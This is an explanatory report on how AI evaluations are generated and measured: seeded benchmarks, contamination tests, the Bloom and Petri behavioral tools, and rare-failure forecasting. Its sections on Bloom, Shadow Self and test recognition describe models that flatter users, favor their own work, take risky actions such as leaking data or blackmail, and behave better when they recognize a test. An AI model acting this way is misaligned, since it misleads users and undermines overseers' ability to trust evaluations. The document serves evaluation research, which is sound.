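A program can easily check a single number or a solved puzzle, but a scientific analysis has many steps and needs detailed grading criteria. If every seed produces new data, someone has to write new criteria for each one. PARAMETR-Bench, which an experimental particle physicist built in 2026, avoids this by generating the data, the true answers and the criteria in one process.

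The tester picks a seed and a difficulty level. The generator creates images, tables and text files, and stores the true answers where the agent can't see them. It then uses those answers to fill in a template for the grading criteria. For a galaxy with a true redshift of 0.02978, one criterion might require the agent to find a value between 0.02928 and 0.03028. The agent has up to ten turns to analyze the data in an isolated computing environment, and a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed.

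The benchmark has four main tasks, all in physics. Each run used four seeds per task, for a total of 16 instances and roughly 1,900 graded criteria. The criteria are far from independent, since an agent that misreads the scale of an image may get every galaxy in it wrong.

Suppose a model passes 55% of the 1,900 criteria. Treating the criteria as independent gives a standard error of about 1 point. But if the model's averages on the four tasks were 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the standard error for new tasks of this kind would be about 10 points. With only four averages, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors (33 points) each way, instead of 1.96 standard errors. Adding more criteria or seeds would hardly narrow this interval.

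The difficulty levels didn't work as intended either. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worst on the hard level but better on the medium level than on the easy one. Each model had only eight instances per level, two for each task, so this could be chance. The levels might also reflect what is hard for people but not for language models. The scoring is a third possible reason, because harder levels contain more data and a single mistake therefore loses a smaller share of the points.

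Producing everything in one process keeps the criteria consistent with the data, but a bug in the generator can corrupt both in the same way. An instance may also fail to test the skill its author intended. One task includes an image of a particle detector's geometry. On one seed, Gemini worked out the geometry from the data without opening the image, a valid shortcut that the developer hadn't considered.

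### Growing 200 shops from one

AI agents that handle customers' requests use tools such as "find this order" or "cancel this order", and companies keep changing those tools. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, March 2026) presents ProEvolve, a method for generating such changes. It starts with an online shop that has 51 tools, 1,000 products and 50 invented users.

ProEvolve represents the shop as a graph. The points are pieces of information, such as a user's ID or an order number. The arrows are relationships between them, or tools that lead from one piece of information to another. A language model proposes changes to the graph, and each shop goes through three kinds of edit in order:

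- **Completion** adds an ability. To let customers buy now and pay later, the shop needs records of payment plans, rules for who is eligible, and new checkout tools.
- **Saturation** adds shortcuts. An agent that had to go from a user to her orders and then to the products gets a single tool for her purchase history.
- **Deprecation** removes tools or information, but keeps another route open where a task requires one.

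ProEvolve then writes the code for the new version and checks that the graph is consistent, that the code runs and passes its tests, and that the edit makes the intended change. The tests passed 90.8% of the time, and most failures came from faulty tests or corner cases. In 96% of the shop versions, no failure came from a bug in the tools. ProEvolve removes versions with such bugs before the next edit. As with Scenic's discarded scenes, this can shift the mix of shops if complicated edits break more often.

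The 200 shops are 50 sequences of four versions, with 15 tasks per version. The original shop appears to be the first version in every sequence, which would leave 150 modified shops. Because these all derive from the original, results in them are weak evidence about how an agent would do in a shop that someone else designed.

Li and colleagues report that the toolsets of two shops differ by 0.976 on average, on a scale where 1 means no tools in common. This average can't describe the complete toolsets if each shop keeps most of the original 51 tools. Two shops that shared all 51 and each had ten of its own would differ by only 0.28. It presumably compares only the tools that changed.

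A language model also rated how realistic the changes were, giving an average of 4.76 out of 5, but this doesn't replace comparing them with how real shops change. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey generated environments and conclude that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and realism need more research.

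The table shows the share of task steps that five agents completed in each version.

| Agent | Original shop | After completion | After saturation | After deprecation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

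A test on the original shop alone would have ranked Qwen3 first, but Qwen3 came last in two of the three later versions. After tools disappeared, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Giving agents a record of their work in earlier versions often reduced tool calls but also the share of steps completed, since some of the advice in the record no longer applied.

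Li and colleagues measure robustness by comparing the last version with the original shop, so their measure also includes the effects of the two earlier edits. GPT-5 lost 0.11 relative to the original but 0.32 relative to the version just before the last, while DeepSeek lost only 0.03 in the latter comparison. Each version also has its own tasks, so even comparing consecutive versions mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the new tasks. Running the same tasks before and after an edit, wherever both versions allow them, would separate the two effects.

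### Testing for contamination with public and private seeds

Memorizing the answers to published instances doesn't help a model when a tester draws new seeds. The tester can also use seeds to detect memorization by publishing some instances, keeping others from the same generator secret, and comparing a later model's scores on the two sets. This isolates memorization better than comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, because the public and private instances come from the same distribution.

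PARAMETR-Bench has begun such an experiment. It published four seeds with the data they generate, to make it as likely as possible that future models will train on them, and kept another four secret. It tested four models on both sets in May 2026, before publication. The results provide a baseline, which is needed because one set may be harder than the other.

Four seeds per task are enough to detect only a large gap. Suppose a model's score on the same task varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 16 instances in each set, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so contamination would have to raise the public score by about 20 points to be detected 80% of the time. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would take about 63 seeds per task in each set.

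A gap of zero between a model's scores on public and private seeds doesn't show that the model is new to the test. If the generator is public, a developer can train the model on thousands of new instances from it, and the model then does well on both sets of seeds. The invented scores below show how different kinds of practice would affect the results.

| What the model practiced on | Public seeds | Private seeds | Tasks from another generator |
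|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The published instances | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Thousands of new instances from the generator | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A wide range of similar work | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the last column distinguishes a model that has learned the generator's patterns from one that has learned a broader skill.

### Seeded generators as training material

Training models on problems from generators is already common. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators of visual reasoning problems for training, each with a program that checks answers. It also describes Reasoning Gym and several similar collections as training tools. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trains models on worked answers from a broad collection of generators.

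Such training can teach a model more than the generator's own patterns. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Its score on MATH, a separate set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, far more than the standard error of 0.7 points on each score. Its GSM8K score rose by only half a point, which could be chance.

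*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for a particular benchmark. The agent first attempts tasks in the target environment. A language model then compares the agent's successes and failures to identify missing skills, such as finding the right customer record. It keeps a skill only if the skill's absence accounts for at least 10% of the failed attempts and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. A language model then writes a seeded generator for each remaining skill. Each seed produces customers, database records and the correct final database state, so a program can grade the agent as it practices.

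This raised the agent's score from about 33% to 48% on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, and from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Describing the missing skills in the agent's instructions produced smaller gains.

The generators keep the benchmark's tools, data formats and rules, so the agent practices on tasks very similar to the test tasks without needing to see the test answers. Private seeds wouldn't reveal this practice. The agent may well have become better at customer service, but its score no longer shows how it would handle a service desk it hadn't trained for.

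Testers could keep the whole generator secret instead of just some seeds, but outsiders then couldn't replay a failure, re-estimate the failure rate or look for mistakes like the one in the toy template's ranges. A compromise is to publish one generator, hold back others that test the same skill in different ways, and release each of those after use. This takes continual work because each new generator needs its own templates, checks and probabilities.

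## Bloom, where a language model writes the scenarios

Someone writing a seeded generator has to specify every template, range and check in advance. That is practical for arithmetic problems or an online shop, but less so for behaviors like flattering a user or encouraging a delusion, which can happen in almost any conversation. Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needs only a description of the behavior to test for. Language models then write the scenarios, play the user and score the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe how the tool works and how they tested it.

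### From a description to a score

A researcher starts with a seed configuration, a file that holds the description of the behavior, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. Despite its name, it is not a random seed like those in Procgen or Reasoning Gym, because it doesn't fix the random choices. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A language model reads the description and examples, then writes a detailed account of the behavior and how it shows itself. The later stages reuse this account.
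2. **Ideation.** The model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the tools (if any) and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions for the model under test.
3. **Rollout.** An agent acts out each scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. The conversation, called a rollout, ends when the agent has brought out the behavior or reached a set number of turns.
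4. **Judgment.** A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. A second judge writes a report on the whole set of rollouts, called a suite.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. It is a failure rate for the distribution that Bloom produces. Two of the four stages are designed to make the tested model misbehave, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in 40% of ordinary conversations.

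One behavior Gupta and colleagues measured is delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. For example, a user might believe she talks to her pet by telepathy. These conversations lasted five turns. Another behavior is self-preferential bias, in which a model that should be a neutral judge favors itself. The model might see several research abstracts of similar quality, learn that it wrote one of them, and have to pick the best. These tests lasted one turn.

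### A distribution without written probabilities

Bloom's distribution is implicit, which means that people can sample scenarios from it but can't write down the probability of each situation. In the file-deletion program, the author set the probability of contradicted permission to 2%, but nobody chose the probability that Bloom's deluded user owns a pet. Someone with full access to the language model could calculate the probability of one exact text, because the model computes a probability for each next word. But the probability of a situation is the sum over all the texts that describe it, and there are too many to add up.

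This rules out some of the methods that work for traffic. Importance sampling needs the ratio p(x)/q(x) for every failure, and here a tester knows neither p(x) nor q(x). She can't calculate coverage either, because nobody has a list of the situations in the support. The Good-Turing estimate of what the tests have missed needs independent draws, but when a model writes scenarios in one batch, each depends on those before it. She can still sort the scenarios into groups and reweight the groups if she knows each group's share of real use, for instance from a sample of usage data.

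The distribution also depends on the model under test. The rollout agent reacts to each reply, so a cautious model and a careless one soon end up in different conversations. In Scenic, the traffic a car meets likewise depends on how the car drives.

Researchers can control how varied the scenarios are with a diversity setting. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests has ten base scenarios, and Bloom makes four slightly altered copies of each. As with many instances of a few templates, a tester may learn little more about new scenarios from all 50 results than from the ten base scenarios alone.

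To measure how much scores vary within such groups, Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and also scored five versions of each of ten base scenarios. Scores hardly varied for scenarios with very high or very low averages, but varied a lot for those in the middle. The low variation at the extremes is partly arithmetic, because five scores on a scale from 1 to 10 can average 1 only if all five are 1. The variation in the middle is more informative, because a scenario could also have scored 5 every time. It suggests that small differences in a conversation can lead to either a high or a low score in a borderline scenario, so a tester learns little from running it once.

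### Sycophancy and self-preference in 16 models

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies on four behaviors, including sabotage on instruction and self-preservation. For each model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 rollouts, or 19,200 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, acted out and judged them all.

The models differed most on sycophancy. Anthropic gives elicitation rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5's rate rounds to 0.00 over 300 rollouts, so it failed at most once. If the rollouts were independent, its failure rate on Bloom's scenarios is probably below about 1.6%. The researchers did not let the models reason before replying, so the rates apply only to models used that way. They found elsewhere that reasoning can reduce sycophancy considerably.

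Opus 4.5 had a self-preference rate of 43%, and most of OpenAI's GPT models had rates between 53% and 61%. These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a closer study of this behavior, Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the model's own work as biased, whatever reason the model gave. But a model that picked at random among three equally good abstracts would choose its own a third of the time. The CoinRun tests with moved coins needed a similar baseline.

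Anthropic's test of self-preference, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, has such a baseline. The test measures how much more often a model chooses an option when told that the option is its own. Bloom put four Claude models in the same order as that test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. A random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. But Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom four example transcripts that imitated the earlier test. The match therefore shows that Bloom can reproduce a known test, but not that a test it designs from scratch would give the same order.

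### Telling altered models from ordinary ones

Nobody knows how often a model is sycophantic, so the researchers couldn't check Bloom's rates against true ones. Instead, they altered Claude models with ten system prompts, each telling the model to behave oddly, such as by defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They hid the prompts from the rollout agent and the judge, then ran three suites of 50 rollouts on each altered model and on its unaltered baseline.

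Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviors. The rate of defending objects, for example, was near 0% for the ordinary model and about 70% for the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

These were easy cases. The altered model's instructions on how to behave also served as Bloom's description of what to look for, and most of the differences were large. Success here shows that Bloom can detect a strong, clearly described tendency, but not that it could distinguish a model that misbehaves in 3% of conversations from one that does so in 2%, or measure either rate accurately.

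### When the judge is wrong

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the scores that 11 models gave. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores at 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23. The researchers note that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which probably favored those models.

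With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the best correlation runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would still have a perfect correlation, but it would turn every 6 into a 7, which counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues did find that Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human scores at the two ends of the scale.

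Small errors matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is r, the judge catches a share s of the real failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured rate is

s × r + f × (1 − r).

The table assumes a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged transcripts that are harmless |
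|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |

A tester who knows s and f can solve the formula for r, but 40 transcripts are too few to determine f precisely enough. If 20 of them are harmless and the judge gets all 20 right, its false alarm rate f could still be as high as 14%. More rollouts don't help, because the judge makes the same kind of error on all of them. For rare failures, it is better for people to read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest.

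Having the judge score a transcript again doesn't help much either, because a judge that gives the same score every time may be repeating the same mistake. When the researchers had judges score 50 transcripts five times each, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied more.

A judge model can also score transcripts much as people do but disagree with them about what went wrong. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had five people score each of 50 transcripts. Scores from their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human score. When the people and the judge also marked which specific faults appeared in each transcript, agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Petrova and Burden suggest that the fault descriptions may have been ambiguous, but whatever the cause, the judge's scores are safer to use than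 its explanations.

Sometimes there is no single right answer to compare a judge's verdict with. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people from 12 countries whether an AI's replies in short invented scenes showed problems such as sycophancy or bias. They grouped the answers under 11 questions, such as whether helping a user with a practical task counts as supporting the delusion behind it. Only one question had the same majority answer in every country.

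### How the generator shapes the result

Bloom's error bars show how much the elicitation rate changes when the same models generate a new suite, but not what happens with a different generator. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking for 100 single-turn questions about politics for a test of political bias. They changed one setting of the ideation stage at a time and had another model classify the questions' slant.

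| Ideation stage | Slant of the questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Almost all neutral |
| Grok 4 | The most questions with a Democratic slant |
| Kimi K2 | Many more with a conservative slant |
| Opus 4.1, with web search and links to both parties' sites | Mostly neutral, nearly all about policy |
| Opus 4.1, with one slanted example from each side | More slanted in both directions |

According to the main text, the ideation model's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but according to the appendix, turning reasoning off balanced the two sides almost perfectly.

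If the tested model shows more bias on slanted questions than on neutral ones, its failure rate will depend on which model wrote the questions, even though every suite comes from the same description of political bias.

Leaving something out of the description also affects the result. Ayad and colleagues extended Bloom so that each scenario takes place in one of 12 countries and one of three areas of life (work, health or family). Claude Sonnet 4.5's average political bias score was 8.78 out of 10 when no country was given and 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country were mostly about American conservatives and progressives, while those set elsewhere raised other issues, such as religion and colonial history. This was the largest gap among 78 model-behavior pairs, so the typical effect is smaller, and the 8.78 comes from only nine rollouts. Five of the nine largest gaps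 were on political bias.

The results also depend on the rollout agent. Gupta and colleagues had four agents run the same scenarios on models altered to show three of the odd behaviors. One model was altered to get steadily more cheerful during a conversation. With most agents, it scored about 6 points above the baseline, but with GPT-5 as the agent, the gap was only 1 point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the tested model behaves well or that the agent is bad at drawing the behavior out. Ayad and colleagues chose their agent partly for how much bad behavior it brought out, which makes sense for finding faults but also raises the measured rates.

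Developers often care more about which model is better than about the exact rates. Gupta and colleagues checked whether changing Bloom's settings changed how four Claude models ranked on self-preference. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For random rankings, W averages 1 divided by the number of rankings, rather than 0.

| What changed | Number of settings | Kendall's W | Average W for random rankings |
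|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Length of the conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning effort of Bloom's own models | 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The rankings at different levels of reasoning effort agreed little more than random rankings would (p = 0.21). With only four models and four settings, the test could easily miss moderate agreement, but its result gives no reason to trust the order of the models.

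The researchers add that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias in every configuration. That doesn't fit with a W of 0.38, because W is at least 0.6 when one of four models comes last in all four rankings. Either Sonnet 4.5 didn't have the lowest bias at some level of effort, or the researchers calculated W from a different score.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, found that the model writing the scenarios had a weaker influence on results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original scenarios from outlines, and GPT-5.4 wrote a second set from the same outlines as a check. The two sets' rankings of the tested agents had a correlation of 0.80, and GPT-5.4 did no better on the scenarios it had written itself. The shared outlines probably explain much of this stability, because they determine what each scenario is about, which Bloom leaves to the model.

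A researcher can avoid part of the problem by comparing two conditions within each scenario. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used Bloom to test whether a trained model gives harmful advice after a rude message. Bloom generated 12 scenarios, such as adjusting an insulin dose or fixing a database, and each ran once with a polite user and once with a rude one. Because both conditions cover the same topics, any difference between them comes from the user's tone or from chance. The size of the difference still applies only to scenarios like those 12.

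### Re-estimation after the generator has retired

Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to cite every Bloom result with its seed configuration. Others can use the configuration to re-estimate the result, but only as long as all the models it names are available and unchanged. They can't replay the original run, because each run produces new scenarios and conversations.

The original results could be re-estimated with the same models for less than eight months. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, and requests to it now fail. It retired Sonnet 4.5, the second-best judge, on November 30. Cloud services run by partners set their own dates, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make old models public again. Until then, anyone running the old configuration on Anthropic's platforms has to substitute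 another model at every stage. If the sycophancy rate changes, she can't tell whether the tested model, the scenarios or the judge caused it. With Procgen, the same re-estimation needs only the program's code.

Saving the scenarios solves part of this problem. Bloom can produce single-turn tests with fixed wording, which every model receives unchanged. *Petri Bloom*, a newer version of the tool from Meridian Labs, writes each scenario to a text file that researchers can edit, keep and run several times. It also replaces the diversity setting with named variations, such as adding emotional pressure or changing the user's name, so testers know what differs between two versions of a scenario. In longer conversations, though, a model still improvises the user's side, so even a saved scenario produces a new transcript each time. To repeat a result exactly, researchers also need the transcripts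 and scores, which let others check the judge's work but can't be used to test a new model.

### Petri, which explores instead of measuring

Anthropic had released a related tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes instructions for a situation, and an auditor model looks for worrying behavior in how the tested model handles it. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the first words of the tested model's reply. A judge scores each transcript on many kinds of behavior. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how common it is. Red-team generators that search for failures also produce examples without measuring how often the failures occur.

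Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) scored each model on 181 sets of instructions. The absolute scores depend on how many of these could bring out a given behavior, a number the paper calls "largely arbitrary", so only comparisons between models mean much. With two auditors and three judges, each model received 1,086 scores, but these describe only 181 situations.

### Building scenarios from separate parts

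Model-written scenarios tend to resemble one another, partly because of the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared the raw and trained versions of Llama 3 on open-ended requests and found that the raw model's answers were about three times as diverse but much lower in quality.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, ran into this when they tried to generate scenarios with a single long prompt. The results were shallow and kept to a few patterns, even when they made the model's word choices more random. They therefore built each scenario in steps:

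1. Choose one of five motives, such as saving effort or avoiding oversight, and one of five types of risky action, such as deception or violating privacy.
2. Have a model write the agent's role, its problem, a fact that might tempt it, a safe way out and a risky one.
3. Expand these into a background story with logs and messages.
4. Write working tools for the agent to use.
5. Remove scenarios that are too similar, then have a model check the rest for realism and four other qualities.

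In one example, a hospital's AI summarizes patient records and falls behind as more ambulances arrive. Nobody asks the AI to break any rule, but one of its tools would send the records to an outside service for faster processing.

Choosing the motive and the action first makes part of the distribution explicit. The researchers generated 100 candidates for each of the 25 combinations, so each combination began with a 4% share. The checks kept 1,396 of the 2,500 candidates, and 8,720 of 20,000 in a larger version. If some combinations fail the checks more often than others, the shares become unequal, as happens when Scenic discards scenes, but here anyone can count the candidates that remain in each combination. The details within each combination still come from an implicit distribution.

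Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, which took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios on average. The rate was 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data and 0.3% for blackmail, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of action types. Because those types are declared, a company that worries mostly about data leaks can reweight the results. With a single suite written from a general description of misbehavior, it would first have to sort the scenarios by type.

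### Reviewing the scenarios and freezing the set

Petrova and Burden used Bloom's first two stages to write scenarios for a fixed, public test set. They added some that Petri had found and some that they wrote by hand, and had people review everything a model had written. The reviewers removed scenarios that were unrealistic, irrelevant or of the wrong difficulty. The final set has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, and Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on it.

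One hundred people rated the realism of 100 of the scenarios, with five ratings for each scenario. The average was 4.10 out of 5. Scenarios scored lower, at 3.86, on how likely they were to occur in real use, partly because some are deliberate attacks. These ratings show that a situation could happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

Review on this scale takes a lot of work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had two people check only 160 of its 960 generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their judgments were favorable. Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many bad scenarios the set contains, but most of them remain.

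Freezing the set lets everyone test on the same cases, and it no longer matters if the model that wrote them is retired. But the set is no longer a distribution that others can sample from, because nobody can draw a 905th scenario in the same way without repeating the reviewers' judgments. Because the set is public, future models may also train on it. The overall scores depend on how many scenarios each category has. Resistance to manipulation by attackers, which Petrova and Burden call robustness, was the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. That category has 75 scenarios, or 8% of the total. If all six categories counted equally, its weight would double and those 14 models would score lower.

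Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their scenarios are all in English, reflect mostly Western norms and may miss failures that appear only in real use. Even when reviewers remove the bad scenarios, they can't easily notice that others are missing.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of the tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 4%, but its failure rate with real users could be 10% if it never mistakes them for testers. If the tester improves the scenarios so that the model recognizes only 30% of them, the measured rate rises to 7%, although the model hasn't changed.

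The error can also go the other way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used Petri to examine an Anthropic model after a security incident. It distinguishes a model that suspects its behavior is being tested, which may be more careful, from one that only thinks its surroundings are simulated, which may be less careful because its actions seem to have no consequences. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in more than half of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

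In Bloom's tests of 16 models, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they were in a test. The three Claude models had rates near zero for sycophancy and sabotage, which could reflect good behavior, recognition of the test or both. Recognition alone can't explain the low rates, because Grok 4 also indicated that it was in a test but had rates between 43% and 70% on all four behaviors.

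When Gupta and colleagues removed rollouts if Sonnet 4.5 recognized the test or if the scenario was unrealistic or invalid, the model's rate of self-preference rose slightly. But filtering also changes the mix of scenarios, since some kinds are easier to recognize than others, so the rise doesn't show how much recognition affected the model's behavior.

A filter also can't catch a model that recognizes a test but doesn't reveal it. Petri's scoring rule, which *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces, gives the top score when the model openly states that it is being tested and explains how it knows. It is also unclear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often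 a model acted covertly, and another in which this had at most a small effect.

GPT-4.1 took the risky action in 21.25% of 400 scenarios when Chen and colleagues explicitly told it that its decisions had real consequences, and in 18.75% when they told it that the scenario was fictional. This difference of ten scenarios could easily be due to chance, unless nearly all the changes in the model's action were in the same direction.

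*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the instructions for Petri 2.0 and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' recognition of tests by a median of 47.3%. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and announced an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the system prompt and software that surround the model in real use.

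When Petri 2.0 made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models never noticed them. A model that overlooks an incriminating email hasn't shown what it would do after reading one. Testers can separate these cases by recording both whether the model noticed the opportunity and whether it took it. Chen and colleagues similarly recorded that their models considered the risky action in their reasoning in 24.8% of scenarios and took it in 20.9%, so the models usually took the action when they considered it.

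## Estimating how often a language model will do something rare

A few hundred Bloom conversations are enough to distinguish a model that is sycophantic in 2% of them from one that is sycophantic in 88%. Far rarer failures can still matter because people use these models so much. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one message in a billion led to a serious failure, there would be 2.5 such failures a day on average. For independent messages, the chance of at least one on a given day would be

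1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^2,500,000,000 ≈ 92%.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. So researchers are looking for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer tests.

### Chance in the situation and chance in the response

Whether a language model fails depends on which situation comes up and how the model responds, and both are partly random. The failure rate is still the sum Σ p(x) f(x) from the traffic tests, where p(x) is the probability of situation x. But f(x) is now the probability that the model fails in that situation, so it can be any number from 0 to 1.

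Suppose assistant A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given request, while assistant B always fails on one request in a million and never on the others. Both have a failure rate of one in a million. A tester can measure A's rate by sampling millions of responses to a single request. B's responses to that request would almost certainly all be safe, so she has to try different requests to measure its rate. A user who repeats one request a million times has a 63% chance of making A fail, but can't make B fail unless the request is one of the rare ones it fails on.

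Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead sampled its words and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

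An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good judge makes mistakes over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. But if the judge is equally reliable for all models and requests, Olmo's 17.9% means the judge wrongly flags at most about 2 answers in 100,000, which is too few to explain Llama's 74%.

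Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't an attack. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use.

### Forecasting from a small sample of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in deployment from a sample of queries that may produce none. They measure f(x) for each query and call it the elicitation probability. (Bloom's elicitation rate is instead a share of many conversations.) Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they study how these grow with the number of queries.

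Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A sample of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but Q(1,000,000) requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability f into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f), which rises as f rises. They assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ follows a straight line:

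ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

At the score that corresponds to Q(n), this share is 1/n. Substituting that and solving for Q(n) gives

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(1/a), where c = e^(b/a).

Since a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution from extreme value theory.

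Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer. At one query in a million it is about 1.19, so the method forecasts that one query in a million has an elicitation probability above 10^−1.19, or 6.5%. If the one-in-1,000 value had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast would be 0.13%, so a tenfold error in one measured value can become a fiftyfold error in the forecast.

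Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific answer or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling responses. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

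| What they forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so its errors were less likely to give false reassurance.

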